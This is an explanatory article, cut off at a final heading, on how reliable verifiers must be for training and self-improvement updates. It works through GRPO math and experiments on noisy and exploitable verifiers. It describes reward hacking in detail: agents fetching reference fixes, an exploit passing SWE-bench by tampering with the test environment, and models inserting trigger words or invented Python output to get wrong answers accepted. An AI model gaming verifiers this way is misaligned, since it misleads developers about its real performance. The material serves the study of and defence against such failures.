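# How strong a verification signal must be to justify updating an AI system

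## What does it mean for a check to justify an update?

Developers improve AI systems largely by trial and selection. A model produces answers to a task, or an automated process proposes a change to a system already in use. A verifier checks each answer or change, and the developers reinforce or adopt what passes. A verifier is any procedure that scores or accepts an output or a proposed change, such as a program, another model, a proof checker or a person. An update is any change to a system that follows from a verifier's result. It may alter the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its instructions, its tools, or the choice of which saved version goes into service.

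Verifiers make mistakes, and an update based on a mistaken verdict can raise a system's scores while making it worse at its job. A pass therefore justifies an update only if it shows that the update is likely enough to improve the system in the way its developers intended, after accounting for how strongly the process has already optimized for passing.

### One task, five kinds of evidence

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. For a list of odd length, the median is the middle number after sorting, and for a list of even length, it is the average of the two middle numbers. The model's function sorts the list and always returns a single middle element. It correctly returns 2 for [3, 1, 2], but it returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], where the median is 2.5.

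The model might simply report that the function works, but it could produce that report just as easily if the function didn't work. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that writes verifiers automatically, gives the example of an agent that says it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't. Where the database bears on the question, the system's verifiers rely on the database instead of the agent's claim. An unsupported claim of success might justify running a further check, but it could hardly justify training, since rewarding such claims would mostly produce more of them.

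A second model might judge the code and approve it. Its approval is some evidence that the code is correct, because a good judge could have spotted the even-length case, but two models trained on similar text may well both miss it. The approval could justify preferring the function to one the judge rejected.

Visible tests provide stronger evidence, but a failure tells us more than a pass. Failing one would be a good reason to reject the function, provided the test is correct. If all the tests happen to use lists of odd length, the faulty function passes, and so would a program that merely stored the expected answers. Hidden tests prevent a program from passing with stored answers, and they would expose the bug if they included an even-length list. As long as they stay hidden, they are a better basis for choosing between functions or assigning rewards.

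A formal proof can cover every possible list, which no finite set of tests can do. But it shows only that the function meets a specification, the formal statement of what the function must do. Suppose the specification for a median function requires only that at least half the numbers be no larger than the result and at least half be no smaller. A function that returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] can meet this specification, although the usual median is 2.5. A proof checker would accept a valid proof that the function meets the specification, even though the function is wrong. Such a proof justifies relying on the function only as far as the specification captures what people wanted.

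All five verdicts concern one function, but an update changes the model, which will write thousands of other functions. The verdicts affect those later functions through the training algorithm.

### Sampling, checking, updating

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the training loop of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward. The model samples a group of answers to the same prompt. The verifier compares each answer with a key, or runs it against tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make better-rewarded answers more probable, and the changed model samples again.

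A widely used algorithm for the adjusting step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier practice trained a separate model to predict how well an answer ought to score. GRPO drops that model and compares each answer with the others in its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward and A is its advantage. The update makes the answer more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. Suppose the model samples four functions that compute a median, and the visible tests contain only lists of odd length. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

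| Function | Right? | Passes the tests? | Advantage from the tests | Advantage from a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct median | Yes | Yes | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| One middle element in every case | No | Yes | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Middle element, list never sorted | No | No | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Crashes | No | No | −1.00 | −0.58 |

The last column uses the oracle reward, the score that a perfect verifier of the intended goal would give, which researchers have only in controlled experiments. With the actual tests, the faulty function gets the same advantage as the correct one, and the correct one's advantage is smaller than it would be under the oracle reward. The result would be worse if the tests compared printed text and the correct function printed 2.0 where the expected output was 2. The tests would then reject the correct function and accept only the faulty one, giving the faulty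 function an advantage of +1.73 and the correct function −0.58. The formula depends only on reward, not on correctness, so GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives", as Gupta and Joshi put it.

When every answer in a group receives the same reward, each reward equals the mean, and the group contributes almost nothing to the update, "however many of those rollouts were wrong" (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). Under GRPO, the model therefore learns very little from a verifier that approves everything. A verifier does harm when it rewards some wrong answers more than others, because GRPO magnifies that difference. The basic version in *DeepSeekMath* also gives every token (word fragment) the advantage of the whole answer, so the update reinforces a bad step inside an accepted answer along with the good ones.

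The same logic applies to loops that never change the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues point to agents that rewrite their own code, where each round uses a verifier's verdict to select the next version. They argue that if the verifier has a flaw, the loop optimises for that flaw.

### Errors, reward hacking and optimisation pressure

A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. Youden's index combines both error rates into one number, the share of right outputs accepted minus the share of wrong outputs accepted. What counts as an error depends on what the developers intended. Gupta and Joshi note that if the goal is valid reasoning and not just a correct final answer, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

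Even after careful review, tests can reject valid solutions or accept wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues recount how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were drawn from those that passed the screening, but a later audit found that 26 of them had tests that accepted wrong patches.

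Reward hacking means scoring well with the verifier without achieving what the verifier was meant to measure. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as models converging during training on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. In the report *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), who develop the Qwen models, treat it as a special case of the false positive. Ordinary false positives arise passively from gaps in a test suite, whereas in reward hacking the agent's own actions cause the false positive, for instance when it fetches the original fix from the internet. In the team's training data, 4.32% of attempts retrieved solution material in this way. Of those, 72.34% passed the tests, compared with 59.99% of all attempts, so training on the tests alone would favour this behaviour. From their reading of the literature, Gupta and Joshi judge that the errors a model can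 learn to trigger are the most dangerous kind.

How much an error matters depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the process selects outputs for a high score. One measure of this is the number of candidates. Suppose a judge accepts one wrong program in a hundred, at random, and the task is so hard that every candidate is wrong. The chance that the judge accepts at least one program is 1% with a single candidate and about 63% with a hundred.

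For training, the usual measure of pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. It is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of the trained model's probability for an output divided by the starting model's probability for it. It is zero when the two models behave identically. If a trick appears in 1% of the starting model's answers and training raises that to 2%, the divergence on this one feature is about 0.004; at 50% it is about 1.6. GRPO as first published subtracts a penalty proportional to the divergence, which limits the pressure by keeping the model near the starting model. But in the iterative version in *DeepSeekMath*, the reference model is reset to the current one at the start of each round, so the penalty limits drift within each round but not total drift. Many implementations omit the penalty, according to *On the optimization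 dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei (2025) takes an optimistic view in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He notes that many tasks, such as sudoku, are far easier to check than to solve. His "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He considers a task verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely ("low noise"), and solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

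The law seems right for some problems. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, the sort of problem Google's AlphaEvolve system attacks by guessing and checking at scale. If the program checks the geometry exactly, any hexagon that passes as smaller is in fact smaller, so more optimization pressure only helps.

His broader evidence is weaker. He observes that most popular AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them, but "solved" means solved according to the benchmark's own verifier. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official verifiers were quick, needed few resources and were easy to run in parallel, but they ran their tests inside an environment that the agent could modify and relied on the output.

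They lacked soundness. By the standard definitions, given in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), a verifier is complete if it accepts correct answers and sound if it rejects every possible wrong answer to every problem. A false-positive rate is an average over some set of outputs, usually collected before training, whereas soundness concerns the worst output that anything could produce, and optimisation moves the model from the average towards the worst. Low noise, as Wei defines it, is a correlation, and a high correlation is compatible with a few disastrous exceptions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports such exceptions in verifiers for mathematics. Empty characters or garbled text easily fooled every verifier tested that writes out its judgement, and verifiers that classified answers more accurately were not reliably harder to hack.

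The Qwen Team go further and argue that for coding agents the old asymmetry is reversing, because producing a plausible solution has become easier than reliably checking it. They say a verifier must be practical to run at scale, reflect what the user wanted, and hold up under optimisation. Wei's list covers the first requirement and much of the second but omits the third, which is the main gap in the law. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* gives an example of a checker failing under optimisation. In its controlled training experiments, when a checker examined only the final labels in a rule-finding puzzle, models learned shortcuts that got labels accepted without working out the rule. A checker that also required consistent answers to logically equivalent versions of the puzzle removed the shortcuts.

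Requiring a learned verifier to be sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer, can greatly increase the number of mistakes made in learning it. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers a learner that must identify the right verifier among a finite set by seeing examples one at a time. If the learner may both accept wrong answers and reject correct ones, the number of mistakes need only grow with the logarithm of the number of verifiers. If it must never accept a wrong answer, some sets can force it to make one mistake fewer than the number of verifiers. With a thousand verifiers, it could be forced to make 999 mistakes instead of roughly ten.

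### What a verdict can be used for

The mildest use of a verdict is to flag something for a person to review. A false alarm wastes some of the reviewer's time, and a missed problem leaves things as they would have been without the check.

A veto goes further because it blocks an output without human review. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026), a system for legal questions in India, blocks any answer whose chain of citations does not exist in its graph of court decisions, and after two failed revisions it reports that it has no verified answer. The graph covers only 51 cases, so the system would also block a sound argument that relies on a genuine precedent missing from the graph. That may be acceptable where an invented citation could do real harm. A veto relies only on the check's rejections, and passing it means that the check found nothing wrong.

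Choosing among candidates also relies on the check's acceptances being correct. The Qwen Team filtered groups of four candidate answers with a judge that operates web pages in a live browser. A selection error affects only one choice unless the developers then train on the selected answers, as the Qwen Team did.

When developers use the verdict as a training reward, they apply it many thousands of times, to outputs that earlier verdicts have already shaped. A recurring error can teach the model a persistent behavior, which may also appear on tasks that the verifier never checked. Still, training produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, which developers can test and discard. They lose that protection when they adopt a lasting change, because the new prompt, tool or model is then used on real cases. If nobody kept the old version, they may be unable to fully undo the change.

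Bayes' rule partly determines how strong a verdict has to be. *Odds Law* (2026) states the relevant form, in which acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by the rate at which the verifier accepts right outputs divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If a verifier accepts 90% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, this ratio is 9. When half the proposed changes are good, 90% of the accepted changes are good. When only one in a hundred proposed changes is good, about 8% of the accepted changes are good.

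Adopting a change is worthwhile on average when the odds that it is good exceed the loss from a bad change divided by the gain from a good one. If the loss and gain are equal, a 90% chance that the change is good is ample. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the chance must exceed 99%. To meet that threshold when half the proposed changes are good, a verifier that accepts 90% of the good ones must accept fewer than 1% of the bad ones. If only one in ten is good, the limit drops to about 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the verifier's errors are independent of how the change was produced, and optimisation pressure tends to make that assumption false.

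No gate can avoid the trade-off between accepting bad changes and rejecting good ones for every possible kind of change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that when proposed changes may be arbitrary programs that refer to themselves, no procedure that always finishes can both reject every change that fails to improve the system and accept every change that would improve it. Practical systems restrict the changes they consider so that the theorem doesn't apply, or they tolerate one of the two errors.

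There is also no standard threshold. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, measure a verifier by its correlation with a trusted reference, from −1 to 1, and make the required minimum depend on how harmful it would be to accept a bad change. Their data did not establish that minimum. The point at which weak verifiers began to do harm shifted by 0.15 in either direction depending on how many simulated runs the check averaged over, and they conclude that a threshold from one benchmark would not carry over to another.

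## How accurate must a check be if its errors are random?

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact theoretical threshold for a verifier whose errors are random. For training with GRPO to help, the verifier only has to be more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Errors are random in this sense if, once we know whether an answer is right, nothing else about the answer affects the chance of a mistake. A perfect checker connected to a faulty cable that reversed one verdict in five at random would err in this way.

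### Where the threshold comes from

With TPR for the share of right answers accepted and FPR for the share of wrong ones, Youden's index, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests, is

J = TPR − FPR = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

Now take one prompt, and let p be the share of the model's answers to it that are wrong. The share of answers that pass, q, is a weighted average of the two acceptance rates, and because each reward is 1 or 0, its standard deviation σ(p) follows from q:

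q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR = TPR − J × p

σ(p) = √(q × (1 − q))

In a large group, GRPO's formula gives a right answer an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ(p), which simplifies to J × p/σ(p). For a wrong answer the average is (FPR − q)/σ(p), or −J × (1 − p)/σ(p). Subtracting the second from the first gives the expected advantage gap:

gap = J / σ(p)

Leniency towards everyone doesn't affect the sign of the gap, because it raises the mean along with the individual rewards.

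To see what the gap does to the model, Rad and colleagues treat the choice between a right and a wrong answer as a single probability that training nudges in small steps. With η for the learning rate, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ(p)) × p² × (1 − p)²

The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, once from averaging the update over right and wrong answers, and once because an update of a given size changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Learning is therefore slow on prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

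When the model gives some right and some wrong answers, everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above 0, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero. If J is exactly 0, the average update is zero and the model changes only through random sampling. If J is below 0, the share of wrong answers grows towards one as training continues. A model that never produces a right answer learns nothing whatever the value of J, because there are no right answers to reinforce.

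### The code-generation test

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the test results as the truth and reversed verdicts at random, at rates they chose. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, used groups of eight answers and had no KL penalty. The accuracies below are averages over five runs, measured on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of these at the first attempt.

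| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved at first attempt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. Even a verifier that rejected 70% of right answers improved the model, but a slightly misleading one left the model almost unable to solve the problems.

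The speed of that collapse is harder to explain. If every problem had the average share of wrong answers, the pull towards wrong answers at J = −0.1 would start out less than a tenth as strong as the pull towards right ones under the perfect verifier. Yet accuracy fell further at J = −0.1 than it rose under the perfect verifier in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers, which ran over the length limit and automatically scored zero, lowering J further. So the experiment supports the boundary at J = 0 better than it supports the predicted speeds.

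### A rule checker and a model judge

Real verifiers can wrongly reject and wrongly accept answers at different rates. Gupta and Joshi cite two examples from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), both measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. A checker that compared final answers by fixed rules rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

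Suppose both verifiers err at random at those rates, and nine in ten of the model's answers to a hard prompt are wrong (p = 0.9).

| | Perfect verifier | Rule checker | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| Share of answers accepted (q) | 10% | 9.0% | 38.6% |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.487 |
| Expected advantage gap | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 100% | 100% | 22% |

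In the judge's column, only about 22% of the rewarded answers are correct, because the judge accepts so many of the plentiful wrong ones. That is still higher than the 10% of all answers that are correct, so the judge's approval is some evidence that an answer is right. An accepted wrong answer has an advantage of about +1.26 and a rejected one about −0.79. Because the judge rejects two-thirds of the wrong answers, their average advantage is −0.10, while right answers average +0.93, so the expected update points in the right direction.

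The same judge would be very unreliable for deciding whether to adopt a single change. With the same odds beforehand, adopting a change because the judge approved it would be a mistake 78% of the time. Training can use such weak evidence because it averages over many verdicts instead of relying on any one.

That averaging requires many groups and small steps. With p = 0.9, all eight answers in a group are wrong 43% of the time. A perfect verifier rejects all of them, so the group has no effect on the model. The judge accepts some and rejects others in about 96% of such groups, which pushes the model towards whichever wrong answers happened to pass. If the errors are random, these pushes cancel out over many groups, but a large step can do damage before they do. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) derives a condition that guarantees an expected gain from a self-improvement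 step. The condition depends on the amount of noise and the step size, as well as on whether the signal points the right way. A positive J is enough for the idealised equation, which assumes small steps.

### Does noise only slow learning down?

Rad and colleagues argue that as long as J is above 0, training with a noisy verifier reaches the same final accuracy as training with a perfect one, but takes longer. They estimate that it needs roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5.

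That estimate leaves out σ(p). In the example above, the judge has J of about 0.5, but its gap is less than a third of the perfect verifier's, so learning on that prompt would start at less than a third of the speed. The delay also grows towards the end of training. According to the paper's analysis, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² under a perfect verifier, where t is training time, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are any false negatives. Reducing the remaining errors by a factor of 100 then takes 100 times as long instead of 10 times. Because training time is limited, a long enough delay in practice lowers the final score.

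How much lower varies widely. The most encouraging result is from an experiment by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe. Qwen2.5-7B began at 4.82% on MATH-500. Training with correct rewards raised its score to 75.85%, and training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still raised it to 72.02%. Reversing 40% of verdicts in both directions leaves a very weak signal, with a J of just 0.2, yet the model kept about 95% of its improvement. At 50%, where J is 0, it failed to learn.

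The failure at 50% matters because a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 can rise even when the rewards carry no information. Gupta and Joshi also describe work in which random rewards raised the score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to the equation above, random rewards should teach the model nothing. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete more than half of the problems from their first 60%. Another is that details of the training algorithm amplified tendencies the model already had. The dispute is unresolved. In the experiment by Lv and colleagues, uninformative rewards didn't produce the improvement, which makes it more likely that the model in the 40% run learned from the remaining signal.

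Not every model was this tolerant of noise. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, although J was then 0.4, twice the value at which Qwen had done well. The theory predicts only slower learning at that value. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on short Python problems. Even without noise, its average score peaked at 0.658 and had fallen to 0.505 by the end. If the model is this unstable under correct rewards, a little noise may be enough to make it collapse, but this is a guess, and the two studies used different tasks.

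Plesner and colleagues also show that the grouping of errors matters. In their main experiment, they reversed the test results for a whole group of answers at once, making a new random choice each time a prompt came up. Qwen3 8B scored 0.890 without noise, averaged over two late checkpoints. Its score stayed within one percentage point of this baseline with up to 20% of groups reversed, fell about two points below it at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. These scores come from only 90 problems, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so that much noise could still cause a modest loss.

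When they reversed results for individual answers or individual tests instead, a rate of only 10% lowered peak scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points across two models, mostly with one or two runs per setting. The difference may come from how GRPO calculates advantages. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage into its exact negative, so if this happens to a share f of groups, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times the clean one. A group whose answers are all wrong still receives identical rewards, so it still has no effect. Individual reversals create false differences inside such groups and also change the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. At p = 0.9 and a 10% error rate, J is 0.8 for both kinds of reversal, but the expected gap is about 2.7 for whole-group reversals and 2.1 for individual ones, so J alone doesn't determine even the speed of learning.

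### Which errors cost more?

In the code-generation test, two verifiers had the same J of 0.3. The model reached 16.0% with the verifier that made only false negatives and 14.6% with the one that made only false positives. Rad and colleagues cite this as support for their late-stage analysis, but that analysis predicts the opposite result, because under it learning should eventually be faster without false negatives.

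Their early-stage formula fits better. When about 87% of answers are wrong, as at the start of that experiment, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers produces rewards with a large standard deviation, which shrinks the gap to 0.68. If the verifier instead rejects 70% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the gap is 1.55. In groups of only eight, the two gaps are closer, at roughly 0.60 and 0.75, because most groups scored by the second verifier contain no reward. The second verifier still has the larger gap, but the order reverses once more than half of the answers are right.

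If this explanation is correct, random false positives do more harm on problems the model mostly gets wrong than on those it mostly gets right. It would be too strong to claim, as a general rule, that precision matters more than catching every right answer. Plesner and colleagues say their own trials with unequal error rates cannot establish such a rule.

### When the endpoint changes too

The claim that noise affects only speed also assumes training without a KL penalty. The penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point just as hard when the verifier is noisy, but the pull from the rewards weakens as J falls. Training settles where the two balance, and in Rad and colleagues' equations that point is closer to the original model when J is smaller. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, similarly prove that when J is above 0, training still improves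 on the starting model but settles at a strictly lower accuracy than it would with correct rewards, however long it runs.

The size of this loss depends strongly on the weight of the penalty. On the earlier prompt, where 10% of answers start out right, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula predicts that with a penalty weight of 1, the model settles at about 45% right answers under the perfect verifier and 23% under the judge. With a weight of 0.1, it settles above 99.9% under both. The formula assumes that each round of training finds the best possible compromise between reward and penalty, which real training doesn't, but it suggests that a light penalty is not enough to explain a large loss.

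Independent random errors can cause large losses. Gupta and Joshi report that in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, such errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The runs used a fixed budget and a KL penalty but omitted ratio clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. In a short follow-up, restoring clipping raised the score under noisy checks by about 6 points, so part of the loss probably came from the setup. Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues propose ways to correct the update when the error rates are known.

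"Rate, not fate" is therefore best read as a statement about unlimited training in small steps with no penalty. For an actual training run, a J above 0 is close to a minimum requirement. A J of 0.2 has been enough for one model, but 0.4 was too little for another.

### The assumption that carries the result

All of this assumes that the errors are random. Cai and colleagues explicitly assume that the two error rates are the same for every prompt and answer, and that a mistaken verdict does not depend on which answer the model sampled. They add that real verifiers can violate these assumptions, for instance when a stock phrase makes a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer.

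An average J can be misleading when J varies between prompts. If easy and hard prompts are equally common, a verifier with J = 0.85 on the easy ones and −0.2 on the hard ones has an average of 0.325, but on the hard prompts it rewards wrong answers more often than right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without an answer key, that wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. They also report that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started. On an equal mix of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62, which would be more than enough if the errors were random.

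Differences in error rate between answers to the same prompt are more serious still. If the judge that accepts 33.6% of wrong answers accepted exactly those written in a certain format, instead of a random third, its error rates measured before training would be the same and its J would still be 0.502. But a wrong answer in that format would pass every time, while a right answer would pass 83.8% of the time, so the wrong answer's average advantage would be +1.26, against +0.93 for the right one. Training would favour the format over the correct answer, and as the format spread, the judge's false-positive rate would rise and its J would fall.

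## What happens when the system can learn to trigger the errors?

A judge that accepts every wrong answer in a certain format makes a systematic error, because its mistakes depend on a property of the answer. A model can learn to write in that format, but it can't learn to cause random errors, because nothing it writes changes their odds. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Averaging over many verdicts removes the noise but leaves the bias, so training can raise the score by increasing the bias instead of the quality.

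A 2026 study by Egashira and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi take their distinction between random and systematic errors from this study and apply it throughout their survey.

### An arithmetic task with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. A program can compute the right answer exactly, so the researchers could calculate the oracle reward throughout training and plant errors of their choice in the verifier that supplied the training reward. Each run took 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four answers per question.

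They distinguish four outcomes. Training is ideal if accuracy rises as it does with a perfect verifier, and delayed if it rises more slowly towards a similar level. In a plateau, accuracy stalls well below that level. In a collapse, it falls, here almost to zero. The table shows the share of first attempts at 500 new questions that were correct.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
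| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delayed |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delayed |
| Rejects right answers that lack a certain formula bracket | 85.1% | 84.6% | Delayed |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
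| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

"Delayed" may understate the harm in some of these runs, since random false negatives still left OLMo 13.5 points short after 500 steps. But systematic false positives were much worse, and the pattern held with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and, in shorter runs, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

Systematic false negatives did much less harm, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer written in English. At first almost every right answer failed, but accuracy began to improve after Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. When a model learns to avoid false negatives, the verifier becomes more accurate on the answers the model now writes, whereas learning to trigger false positives makes the verifier less accurate.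 But if a verifier rejects everything in some subject area, the model has no way to avoid the false negatives and can learn nothing there.

The near-miss rule shows how a plateau arises. For the sum above, whose answer is 1043.9201, a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 940 to 1,148. Getting close is much easier than getting every digit right, and by about step 50 the false-positive rate was near 1. Almost every answer to a question then earned the same reward, which left the algorithm, a variant of GRPO, very little to learn from.

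### Why "python" was worse than "Certainly"

Either word was enough to get any answer accepted, but the models learned to use them very differently. They put "Certainly" in front of mostly correct reasoning. With "python", they wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an output block containing an invented number. In one case, the correct answer to 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 was 79.637, but the model's invented output was about 33.05 and its final answer was −33.054.

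The "python" run also destroyed ability the model had before. Given 16 attempts per question, Qwen got at least one right on 86.2% of questions before training and on only 4.0% afterward. After the "Certainly" run, the figure was 90.0%, about the same as after training with a perfect verifier. That model could still answer the questions correctly, but less reliably.

To measure the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

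C(t) = the average oracle advantage of the answers that contain t

In the earlier example of four median functions, the right one has an advantage of +1.73 under the oracle reward, and each wrong one has −0.58. C(t) is about +0.58 if the trigger appears in the right answer and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong answers. A positive value means the habit that comes with the trigger tends to occur in correct answers.

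They then tested the idea on ordinary three-word phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of untrained OLMo's answers. They trained a separate model for each of roughly 60 phrases, with that phrase as the trigger. Four of them illustrate the range:

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | Positive (0.24) | 0.68 |
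| "add the first" | 5.1% | Positive (0.21) | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | Negative (−0.14) | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | Negative | 0.02 |

The phrase "to the result" occurs naturally in steps such as "add 776.7711 to the result", so rewarding it reinforced a reasonable way of doing the sum. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt endlessly without answering.

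Gupta and Joshi summarise these results by saying that accuracy loss follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The product separates the two common phrases, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. "Let me verify" has a product of about −0.008 and did no harm, while accuracy finished 17 points lower with "add the first", which has a product of about +0.011. The two factors are more informative separately. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rare ones died out as correct answers, which seldom contained them, took over. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct work and led to a plateau, even when they started out fairly rare.

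Conditional advantage cannot be calculated for an unknown flaw, because the calculation requires both the oracle reward and a known trigger. This makes it more useful for explaining damage than for predicting it.

### Which flaws will a model exploit?

A trigger that works only some of the time is much less dangerous. When "python" got wrong answers accepted half the time, neither model exploited it, and training was close to ideal. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100.

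Expected reward seems to explain the half-time result better than Gupta and Joshi's suggestion that the conditional advantage is too low. Conditional advantage, as defined above, doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. Under the 80% trigger, an invented output earns 0.8 on average. Honest arithmetic earned about 0.2 at the start of training and could eventually earn about 0.9, so cheating earned more at first and less once the model had learned enough arithmetic. At 50%, honest arithmetic overtakes cheating much sooner, and at 100% it never does.

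Exploitation also depends on the model. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote the word "python" during training, so a flaw that had ruined two other models had no effect on it. But the near-miss rule hurt it more. Training collapsed at every tolerance they tried except 0.0001, where it plateaued. They suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not lead it to improve.

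Some triggers are hard for a model to learn to produce. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain length range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3 and training was only delayed. A range around 300 was worse, probably because the models' answers settled at about that length anyway.

### When accepted errors take over

The theory for random errors, in which the sign of J sets the direction of learning, does not extend to errors that the system can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for exploitable errors under GRPO-style updates the largest gap in the field. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) fill part of this gap in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct answer. They also assume that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in infinitely small steps, whereas GRPO does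 not follow that exact gradient and takes steps of finite size.

They divide answers into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the direction in which a change to the weights raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

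The first term measures a side effect of learning. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers, and negative if they favour correct answers over accepted errors. The second term, which is never negative, reflects how training reinforces accepted errors more strongly as their share of the accepted answers grows, because they contribute to the update in proportion to that share.

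This helps explain why a trigger's starting frequency matters. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness rose along with reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

They also prove that the training record alone cannot reveal the problem. Two situations can be identical except that every accepted answer is right in one and some accepted answers are wrong in the other. The verifier returns the same rewards in both, so the updates and logs are also the same, and an alarm that uses only those logs must go off equally often in both. A rising reward is therefore not evidence that the verifier still works. Detecting the problem requires information about correctness from outside the training record.

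### Repairing a run with occasional checks

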